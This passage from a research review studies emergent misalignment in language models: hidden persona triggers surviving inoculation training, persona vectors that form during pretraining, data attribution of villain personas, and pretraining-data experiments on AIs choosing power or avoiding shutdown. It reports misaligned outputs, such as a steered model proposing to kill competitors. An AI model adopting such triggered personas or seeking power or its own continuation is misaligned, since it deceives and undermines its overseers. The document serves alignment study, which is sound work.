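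In a more extreme test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When it was present, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Models trained with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly didn't do this without a system prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time when that prompt was restored. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also revived the persona in some models. This is hard to explain in purely Bayesian terms, because the sentence's meaning should have made the Hitler persona less likely. The models seem to have associated the persona partly with the prompt's wording.

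Adding good data can also leave misalignment in some contexts. In the two-persona formula, each ordinary helpful example lowers the villain's probability in every context. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture containing 20% insecure code, its misalignment rate on the standard questions was below 0.4%, and a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string raised it to 22.3%. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier found that safety training on chat data removed misalignment in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

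The hidden effect varies with the training method. In one experiment, researchers trained models on deliberately wrong trivia answers, then repeated the training instruction when testing them. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's replies, but 11.6% after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training replies included written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues think these two factors help explain Anthropic's better results, since the model there trained on its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning. They also note that MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the 75 to 90% reduction without the training instruction.

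Later work has tried to narrow the set of triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) gives the inoculation instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements, or negations of the instruction, so the model is trained on good behaviour under prompts that might otherwise become triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces the plain instruction with an invented word, but finds that the model remains sensitive to related cues such as "quarantine mode".

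### Where the analogy fails

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains these networks, adjusts the parameters in small steps that make the training replies more probable. It differs from Bayesian updating, which counts each example once and gives the same result in any order. The result of gradient descent can depend on the order of the examples, the size of the steps and the number of passes through the data.

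The difference can be large even in the two-persona mixture. Let w be the villain's weight, θ his log-odds, and R the likelihood ratio for one example. The slope that gradient descent follows is:

d log P(y | x) / dθ = w(1 − w)(R − 1) / (1 + w(R − 1))

If the villain has a weight of 1 in 1,000 and an example favors it by 0.01 nats, Bayes' rule adds 0.01 to the log-odds, but this slope is only about 0.00001. The slope shrinks with w because a persona with almost no weight contributes almost nothing to the model's prediction. With a fixed step size, the number of such examples needed therefore grows roughly as 1/w. Removing 99.9% of the villain's sources would then multiply the selecting data needed by about a thousand instead of doubling it.

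Real training probably follows neither rule exactly. No single parameter holds the villain's weight, and common training algorithms such as Adam enlarge small but consistent gradients, which brings their behaviour closer to the Bayesian case. The claim that removing 99.9% of the sources only doubles the data needed is therefore a prediction to test, and a poor basis for deciding how much to filter. Nadaf found that the first gradient step of fine-tuning already pushes the model towards broad misalignment, and that this push depends on the intent implied by the examples. This is consistent with the direction of change in the Bayesian account, but does not establish how fast the change happens.

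The mixture model also keeps the personas fixed and changes only their weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compared how models answered questionnaires as various characters before and after harmful fine-tuning. Afterwards, the models portrayed the characters more crudely, with more all-or-nothing answers. In the formula, training had changed the probabilities Pₖ as well as the weights. A model that has become worse at portraying every character may need a different remedy from one that has only shifted toward the wrong one.

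Marks and colleagues call the strict conditioning view "somewhat too strong" for related reasons. They cite studies that found some internal features only in post-trained models, although in one study these were under 1% of the total. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task that Claude prefers and a harmful one. In one version, the model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The base model typically gave each result about half the time. If post-training had only updated the model's picture of the Assistant, the results of the user's coin toss should have stayed about even. One explanation they offer is that the Assistant's traits leak into other text the model writes, including text in other characters' voices.

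## Are the personas in the model before fine-tuning begins?

The mixture formula assumes that the villain persona already exists in the model before fine-tuning on insecure code begins. A finished assistant's ability to play a villain could come from pretraining or from post-training. To find out which, researchers have examined the activations of base models, including models partway through pretraining.

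### How to extract a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice. Runjin Chen and colleagues devised the usual way of finding one in 2025, for finished assistants. Viktor Moskvoretskii, Dominik Glandorf and colleagues describe it in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* and adapt it to base models. The method has four steps:

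1. Write pairs of prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that brings out its opposite.
2. Have the model respond to the same questions under both, and have a second model score each response from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence. Keep only responses that score above 50 on both.
3. Average the activations at one layer of the network over each set of responses.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

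In symbols, v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻, where h̄⁺ is the average activation under the trait prompts and h̄⁻ is the average under the opposite prompts. The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as question topics and English grammar.

Researchers then test the vector by steering the model with it:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, so c = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. If the steered model answers neutral questions more maliciously than before, the direction affects behaviour and isn't just correlated with it.

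Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave them passages to continue. Each passage described a man called Alex as either cruel or kind and ended mid-sentence, for example with "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They combined five pairs of descriptions with 20 situations to get 100 prompts for each side of a trait. The steering tests used 20 other situations, with no description of Alex.

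### Four traits during pretraining

The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints, or copies saved during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose 17 of them, saved after between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens of training, most from early in the run. They looked for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. At 21 billion tokens, the model still wrote clumsily, but steering already had an obvious effect. Given the prompt "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business", the unsteered model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

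The researchers also tested random directions and vectors built from the same responses with shuffled labels, because a strong push in any direction might make a weak model write strange things. Neither control made the traits more common, and the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large as the controls did.

Some traits appeared earlier than others. The evil vector was close to full strength almost as soon as the researchers could extract it, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that malice is simple and common online, whereas jokes require more skill with language. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the training text. Humour was easier to steer in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model on which they repeated the study, so the difference between traits depends partly on the model.

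The real onset may be earlier than 0.22%, because a model might represent malice before it can write a malicious sentence. The method would miss this, since it needs coherent text that expresses the trait, and the first checkpoints could not produce it.

These directions appear early in pretraining, long before anyone fine-tuned the model, but that does not show whether it took many documents or only a few to form them. Thirteen billion tokens is a tiny share of the corpus but about 6,500 times the estimated size of the insecure-code dataset. Either a few vivid stories or millions of ordinary pages within those tokens could have made the directions appear that early.

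### Do the vectors survive post-training?

Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished OLMo assistant, and vectors from later checkpoints generally steered it more strongly. Post-training had first taught the assistant to imitate example replies, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make it favour the better reply in each pair, and finally trained it on tasks whose answers a program can check.

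Steering towards impoliteness became less effective after the first stage, probably because the example replies were polite. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective only after DPO, and the last stage made little further difference. Post-training therefore weakened the effect of these directions but did not remove it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training "only tunes" the persona's "volume". The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it followed four traits chosen in advance and would have missed a trait that post-training created.

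The results for Apertus were more mixed. Its first available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining), already had persona vectors. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still steered the finished assistant, but evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens, out of 15 trillion in total, had almost no effect on it. This is a problem for the claim that personas are fixed early, but less of one for the hybrid account, which only requires the persona to be in place when fine-tuning begins.

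### What a cosine of 0.3 means

In OLMo, the earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so the early vectors pointed mostly in other directions. Steering with an early vector at a strength of 0.55 would move the activations only about 0.165 along the final direction.

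Even so, 0.3 is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. The early and final vectors are therefore related, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call them the same direction.

Another of their experiments helps to interpret the number. They extracted evil vectors from the final base model using three formats: dialogues, short stories and descriptions of Alex. The cosines between these vectors were all below 0.5, although the vectors came from the same checkpoint. Each vector still made the model more malicious in the other formats. The story vector raised the evil score in dialogues by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the dialogue vector.

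Two vectors with a low cosine can therefore still represent related traits. But if many different directions can make a model more malicious, successful steering doesn't show that one direction has lasted since the start of training. The model probably has a family of related directions that changes as it learns. The kind of evil also changed, with sadism becoming more common in the malicious continuations of both OLMo and Apertus as pretraining went on. The early vectors show that the model could represent some form of malice, though it may have been cruder than the later model's.

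### The Assistant Axis

The helpful Assistant may also come partly from pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three fine-tuned assistants to play 275 roles, including consultant, teacher, bard and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from fantastical characters to professionals such as reviewers and analysts. The default Assistant was near the professional end.

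The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average across the other roles. Shifting a model's activations along this axis changes how readily the model gives up its usual identity. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

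To see what the axis meant before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the corresponding base models, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. Completions about personality included more words such as "friendly" and "kind". The direction that marks the Assistant in the finished model therefore already marked helpful humans in the base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from these human personas and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

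They also repeated the analysis on the Gemma base model as it read text that the finished Gemma had written in its various roles. The three main directions of variation closely matched those of the finished model, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Both models processed identical text, so the result shows that the base model distinguishes the roles in much the same way when it reads them, but not that it would write them in the same way.

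### Do base models and assistants share features?

Persona vectors only capture traits that a researcher decides to look for. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once, without anyone naming the features beforehand. People can often interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. If post-training rebuilt a model's internal representations, an autoencoder trained on the base model should work badly on the finished assistant. Marks and colleagues report that such autoencoders typically still work well, and treat this as evidence that post-training reuses what the model learned in pretraining.

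*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a test on Gemma 2 2B. Researchers replaced the model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. With an autoencoder trained on the base model, the loss (the measure of prediction error) rose by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat version. These increases are very similar, but both are large. A rise of 0.863 cuts the probability of the correct token to about 42% of what it was, on a geometric average. The test also used web text, where a base model and a chat model probably differ less than in conversation. Transfer failed in an earlier Gemma model of the same size.

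For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model of GPT-4o, using pretraining documents. They then applied it to conversations with post-trained versions. Any feature it found in those conversations was a direction it had learned from the base model, before the fine-tuning on bad examples. This doesn't show whether fine-tuning acts through those features. The autoencoder also has no features for anything that post-training adds, because it was trained only on the base model.

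Marks and colleagues worry more generally about what they call a "streetlight effect". Features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns afterwards, so current tools could exaggerate how much the model reuses.

A comparison of two models can also make a feature look new when the base model already had it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied this error in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. A crosscoder learns one set of features for a base model and its chat version together. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, and if its base direction shrinks to zero, the feature appears to be new. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 such features in Gemma 2 2B, but most were not specific to the chat model. Sometimes the crosscoder's training had pushed the base direction to zero even though the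 base model used the feature. Other times the base model represented the same information through a different combination of features.

An improved version of the tool still found features specific to the chat model, including several for refusing requests and one that detects false statements by the user. Another feature responded more than three times as strongly to a question about when the model was scared as to one about when people are scared. A feature like that could be part of how the model represents the Assistant, which suggests that post-training does more than choose among characters fully formed in pretraining. However, Minder, Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in different situations.

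The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those values. In one test on Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared just 30% of their features. So when an autoencoder trained on one model also works on another, this is better evidence that the two models' activations have a similar overall structure than that any particular feature is a basic unit of both models.

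### From traits to characters

Besides a high level of malice, a villain has aims, a way of talking and beliefs about other people. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) examines how a model represents a fuller character like this. It compares a finished Gemma 3 model answering as itself, playing four roles (among them an English teacher and a dog), and writing stories. The roles involved many features, some affecting the tone of voice and others bringing in a subject such as teaching or animals.

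The roles also shared many features with the Assistant, while story characters shared very few. In the middle of the three layers that Danilov and colleagues examined, the Assistant shared 44 features with the roles and only 7 with the stories. The true overlap is probably larger, because they had already discarded features that were about equally active in every setting.

When an assistant plays a villain on request, it may be representing something closer to the Assistant playing a villain than to a villain in a novel. Vectors from base models avoid this problem, so they are better evidence of what the model learned in pretraining. But the vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed through pretraining were for single traits, so they don't show whether whole characters form as early or last as long.

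## Do the personas come from many pretraining documents or a few?

Persona vectors appear early in pretraining, but that doesn't establish how many documents it took to form them. To find out, researchers have used data attribution, which tries to trace behaviour and features back to documents, and have also pretrained models again on altered documents.

### Estimating a document's influence

The most direct way to measure a document's influence is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model with and without the document and comparing the results. This needs a full training run for every document, so nobody does it for a large model. Influence functions, a tool borrowed from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model.

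Let φ be the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a malicious reply, and let L(z) be the model's loss on document z. The estimated influence of z is:

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Training on the document pushes the parameters in the direction −∇L(z), and ∇φ gives the direction that would make the behaviour more likely. The Hessian matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves around the final parameters. Its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the loss curves sharply. A document therefore gets a high score if training on it makes the behaviour more likely without sharply raising the loss on the other documents.

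The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to compute exactly for a language model. EK-FAC approximates it layer by layer. Methods that need less compute leave out the Hessian and compare only the directions of the two gradients.

### How concentrated is the influence?

To measure concentration, researchers rank the documents by influence and calculate what share of the total positive score comes from the top 1%. That share would be 1% if every document mattered equally, and close to 100% if a handful of documents explained the behaviour.

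Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, measured how influence on a model's replies was spread across pretraining passages, using a model with 22 billion parameters. The top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the reply. Influence was therefore far from evenly spread, but 1% of the several million passages scanned is still tens of thousands of passages.

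The absolute scores also suggest that many examples contributed to each reply, as Grosse and colleagues conclude. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely. In the eight cases they plotted for their largest model, no passage scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1. Famous quotations were a partial exception, since the top passages for those always contained the quotation itself.

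In some of the replies, an AI assistant talks about itself, which makes them relevant to personas. In one, a user suggests that the assistant's "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules trade favours, and the assistant refuses. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was about designing a robot's objectives so that it does no damage while exploring. Its score was 0.126, so an extra copy would make the reply about 13% more likely. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passage shared the phrase "race to the bottom" with the reply but had little to do with AI.

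Grosse and colleagues studied models that had only been pretrained. They say their results concern how a reply entered the model's "initial repertoire", not why a finished assistant prefers one reply to another. In this report's terms, they studied capacity, and their results suggest that it comes from many documents rather than a few.

The share of influence held by the top documents is a crude statistic, though. Positive and negative influences can largely cancel out, and counting only the positive ones inflates the total, so Grosse and colleagues suspect that their figures understate the concentration. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) studied a 35-billion-parameter model and found that the top documents held a larger share of the positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, but that their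 absolute influence was much smaller for reasoning questions. A claim that a persona comes from a few documents would need both a high share and high absolute scores.

### From single replies to traits

A trait shows up in many different replies, so tracing one reply may give a poor picture of the trait's origins. Toxic language is the closest thing to a trait that researchers have traced through pretraining and then tested by intervention. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which Coalson and colleagues used a small model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

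This gradual decline is what the diffuse account predicts. However, Coalson and colleagues got a much bigger effect by targeting individual tokens. Penalising the model on about 2% of them during pretraining cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Evidently, a trait can be spread over many documents but depend on a small part of each. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a penalty pushes the model away from toxic text, whereas removal only stops it from learning more. Toxicity is also more a way of talking than a character, since a malicious character can be polite.

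*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying character. It replaced φ with the activation of a persona vector, so that the score estimates how much a training example strengthens "evil" or sycophancy in general. In one test, a model had recommended a black-market weapon for revenge and had also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced this reply to groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. The version based on the evil vector found examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

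Kowal and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues both ranked fine-tuning examples, so neither study shows which pretraining documents gave the model its capacity for evil. They do help show whether the effect of the fine-tuning data comes from many examples or a few. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. When they split the examples into ten groups by influence and trained on each group separately, misalignment generally rose with the influence score across the whole range. The examples in this dataset therefore differ in strength, but no small group of them accounts for all the misalignment.

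### Searching for documents by feature

Running influence functions over a pretraining corpus is expensive. A cheaper approach is to look for documents that strongly activate a persona feature. Kowal and colleagues show how the two approaches are related, by simplifying the influence of a training example z on a persona direction v:

1. Treat the Hessian as the identity matrix, which ignores how firmly the other data holds the parameters in place.
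2. Ignore the differences in how each input's activations respond to the parameters. What remains is how far training on the example would push its own activations along v.
3. Approximate that push by the activations on the example's reply minus the activations on the reply the model would have given anyway.
4. Drop the model's own reply, which leaves score(z) = v · a(z), where a(z) is the activation on the example.

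Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161. The last step has a drawback for studying personas, because a document can score highly when the model already writes like that, in which case training on it would teach the model very little.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues used a very similar score, a feature's average activation over a document's tokens, to rank a million web documents for each of 23 misalignment-inducing features. The features came from four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the documents came in equal numbers from 24 topics.

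The clearest villain feature was in Gemma 3 27B, and its top documents were mostly about dark, manipulative characters, many of them fictional. Other features responded most to accounts of coercion and domination, including first-person stories of abuse and reports of vigilantes who described their violence as self-defence. Most of the top documents for these villain and domination features came from a few topics. The top documents for sarcasm and other rhetorical habits were spread across topics much more widely. For some of the rhetorical features, no topic supplied more than 10% of the top 1,000 documents; an even spread over 24 topics would give each about 4%.

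A single topic, such as "literature" or "entertainment", may cover millions of pages, so this doesn't show that villains come from a few documents and sarcasm from many. A better clue is how quickly activation falls down the ranking of documents. Vetter and colleagues report that it drops by a factor of 3 to 15, depending on the feature, between the top 1,000 documents and the top 30,000. The activations are concentrated, but 30,000 documents are 3% of the sample, and 3% of a corpus of a billion documents would be 30 million.

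A more basic problem is that a feature can activate on documents that played no part in forming it. A feature that detects sarcasm will respond to a sarcastic page written after the model was trained. The companies behind the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used an open corpus instead, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the models were trained on the retrieved documents. Their ranking shows what kind of text each feature responds to. That kind of text probably helped form the feature, but the ranking can't show how much of it was needed.

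### Can the retrieved documents make a model misaligned?

When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the top 1,000 documents they had found for a feature, that feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. In 8 cases, it was among the 200 features that rose most. This suggests that the documents are relevant to the features, although ordinary web text may also change an assistant's features somewhat by moving the assistant away from its usual manner.

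They then tested whether such documents cause emergent misalignment for three of the features. They took the top 50,000 documents, filtered them for quality, and had a language model write a user prompt for each document that the document could plausibly answer. They kept the 1,000 pairs that another model scored highest. In one version of the dataset, GPT-4o mini removed web clutter but preserved the human author's content and tone. In the other, it used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

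The human-written version did not produce coherent misalignment. Its highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in Gemma 3, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Gentler training kept the model coherent but lowered the rate to 0.83%. The synthetic version raised Gemma 3's rate to 10.42%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Synthetic pairs inspired by random web documents reached only 3.96% in the same model, so the villainous content contributed to the misalignment.

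The size of the difference is less certain. Vetter and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the content of the retrieved documents. That fits Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2 the rates of misaligned answers under the same training settings were 6.25% for the retrieved documents and 3.75% for random ones, so most of the effect appeared even with random documents. Across models and settings, the retrieved documents raised the odds of a misaligned answer by a factor of about 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

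The synthetic pairs also worked in a different model from the one whose feature supplied the documents, so their effect can't simply come from a quirk in one model's activations. Gemma 2 reached 10.83% on pairs derived from Gemma 3's villain feature, higher than its best result on pairs from its own feature.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that the synthetic data works as an efficient "pointer" to that persona. This hybrid account would explain why the human-written pages failed. A fan-site page about a villain is what a fan would write, so as an assistant's reply it is hardly better evidence for a villain than for a helpful assistant. A model trained on such pages would most naturally learn that the assistant now writes web pages, and models trained on the unedited documents did often produce text that looked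 like a web page.

However, the experiment doesn't establish this explanation, because the synthetic answers are both machine-written and in the form of an assistant's reply, while the human-written ones are neither. Language models may learn more readily from machine-written text in any form. Separating the effects of form and machine authorship would require human-written replies to users' questions, which Vetter and colleagues propose, and machine-written web pages. Even if the form is what matters, the 1,000 replies could have taught the model to give harmful replies without involving any earlier persona, which would fit the fine-tuning version of the concentrated account.

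The result counts more against the few-documents form of the concentrated account. If a few villain stories were enough to give a model a malicious disposition, one might expect fine-tuning on 1,000 of the most relevant pages to do something similar. Its failure to do so doesn't rule that account out, though, because finished assistants may respond to web text differently from a model in the middle of pretraining.

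### How far can attribution be trusted?

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction, but real training runs of language models usually stop before that. Even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out influence could be misleading for personas. If a thousand pages all teach the model that tyrants are vain, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although removing all of them might change a lot.

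Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked the estimates against cases with known answers. They removed all the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, trained small models with and without them, and kept the test questions that only the model trained on all the sentences got right. A reliable method should rank the removed sentences near the top. For one pattern ("there are few cars", as opposed to "there are all cars"), up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the share was at most 30%, and a simple word-matching search did far better. For facts, the best result was 35%.

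Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For facts learned from Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. A low score in this test may therefore mean that the model learned from indirect evidence rather than that the method failed.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that indirect evidence can matter a great deal for learning grammar. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained it, identified the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained without those 60,000. For every phenomenon and in all five models they tested, this lowered accuracy more than removing similar random sentences did, typically by an extra 12 percentage points. Five phenomena had enough direct examples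 for a comparison, and for these, removing 60,000 direct examples lowered accuracy less than removing the 60,000 indirect ones.

If personas work similarly, searching the pretraining documents for villains would miss much of what taught the model about them. Pages about ordinary grudges, office politics or children's lies might teach the model about a villain's psychology without strongly activating a villain feature. This is only an analogy from small models learning grammar, but it is a reason not to treat a list of villain stories as the source of the persona.

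Which documents rank highest also depends on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or activations, agreed moderately well. Agreement between methods that use different kinds was low and varied with the task. Kowal and colleagues found that simple activation scores worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when it didn't, as when they tried to trace evil answers to fine-tuning on maths problems with mistakes. Vetter and colleagues ranked documents by activations, so influence functions might produce quite a different ranking.

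The documents that most influence the villain persona may also differ from one model to another. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from repeated training runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice.

Matlin and colleagues warn that a readable pattern in the top documents is only a hypothesis about what the model learned from them, because shared vocabulary or writing style can produce the same score. Vetter and colleagues found an example in adult content, where some pages activated features strongly because they described coercion and others because they used the urgent language of advertising.

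### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues avoided these difficulties by changing the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality, longer text in a stage called midtraining. One model got the ordinary corpus. For another, they used a blocklist to find and replace text about AI and about sinister non-human intelligences, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two more models got the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

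In the test, the model was told that it was an AI assistant and chose between two actions, one of which served goals such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. One set of questions was drawn from articles and a second from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first set but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
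|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%. The model trained on the ordinary corpus scored close to chance on the article questions, and the one trained with extra misaligned documents did no worse than chance. Neither result shows a strong inclination towards misbehaviour. The low scores are more informative, because a model can't score as low as 6% without having learned something about how an AI assistant should act.

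Filtering had an even larger effect on the textbook questions, where misaligned choices fell by almost half. These results fit the diffuse account, but Tice and colleagues removed the text all at once, so a few documents within that 9.3% could have caused the whole change.

The aligned documents are a problem for any version of the diffuse account in which data's influence is proportional to its quantity. They made up about 1% of the corpus and, going by the blocklist, roughly a tenth of its text about AI, yet they largely determined how the model answered. They also changed the log-odds of a misaligned choice on the article questions nearly nine times as much as the misaligned documents did. This may be because the web already has many stories about dangerous AI, so another 1% adds little, while detailed accounts of an AI turning down power are rare.

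The aligned documents were still far more numerous than the "few" of the concentrated account. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million synthetic documents in all, with an average of about 2,800 aligned ones for each article question. But they found that far fewer were enough. Models pretrained on the filtered corpus made misaligned choices on 2% of article questions when aligned documents were added only during midtraining, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, and on 4% when they were added throughout. If a late and relatively small addition works as well as one spread over all of pretraining, the model is probably learning from the documents which behaviour belongs to an AI assistant more than it is building up a new character. That looks like selection before post-training, though several hundred thousand documents is a much larger selecting set than 6,000 examples of code.

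It is also unclear how much of a character the models learned from the documents. The models scored almost the same on a test of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and openness. Tice and colleagues also tried stories about virtuous AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, but these were much less effective than the documents written around the test scenarios. If the models were acquiring a generally good character, the stories might have helped more. The synthetic documents did improve answers to the textbook questions, which they hadn't covered, but those questions concern the same sorts of risk.

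Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Under a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on the ordinary corpus still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained with aligned documents. The model pretrained with misaligned documents ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they trained only one model of each kind, so the result could also be due to chance.

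The lasting gap of 25 points limits the hybrid account. Post-training didn't fully override the models' dispositions from pretraining, even with far more examples than the insecure-code dataset. But its safety data was mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, and had little to do with power-seeking or deception by AIs. A selecting dataset may determine the assistant's behaviour only where its examples favour one persona over another, and leave the tendencies from pretraining in place elsewhere.

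## Does a small dataset work by activating personas already in the model?

If a small dataset selects a persona already in the model, the model's existing representation of that persona should become more active after fine-tuning, and the change in behaviour should depend on that representation. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' activations before and after fine-tuning, and by adding or removing the parts that changed.

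### Finding what changed in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the most detailed comparison. They trained a sparse autoencoder on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text to reconstruct the activations in the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using only 64 of the autoencoder's features at each token.

They then fine-tuned copies of the finished GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice. For the advice, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team tested the resulting models with 44 open-ended prompts and a stricter judge than the original insecure-code study used. The judge counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something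 illegal or unethical. The original GPT-4o scored 0% for misalignment, the insecure-code model 20%, and the models trained on bad advice in four of the fields between 56% and 71%. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

The search for the responsible features had five steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts, and calculate how much each feature's average activation changed.
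2. Rank the features by how much they rose, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each of these directions to the activations of the original GPT-4o. For the most promising ones, find the greatest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten features that produce the most misalignment.
4. Subtract the same directions from the activations of the misaligned models, and see whether misalignment falls.
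5. Read the documents and conversations that activate each feature most strongly.

The first step uses prompts already known to produce misaligned answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have. But when Wang and colleagues instead ranked features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning examples, the four most important were still in the top 100.

### The toxic persona feature

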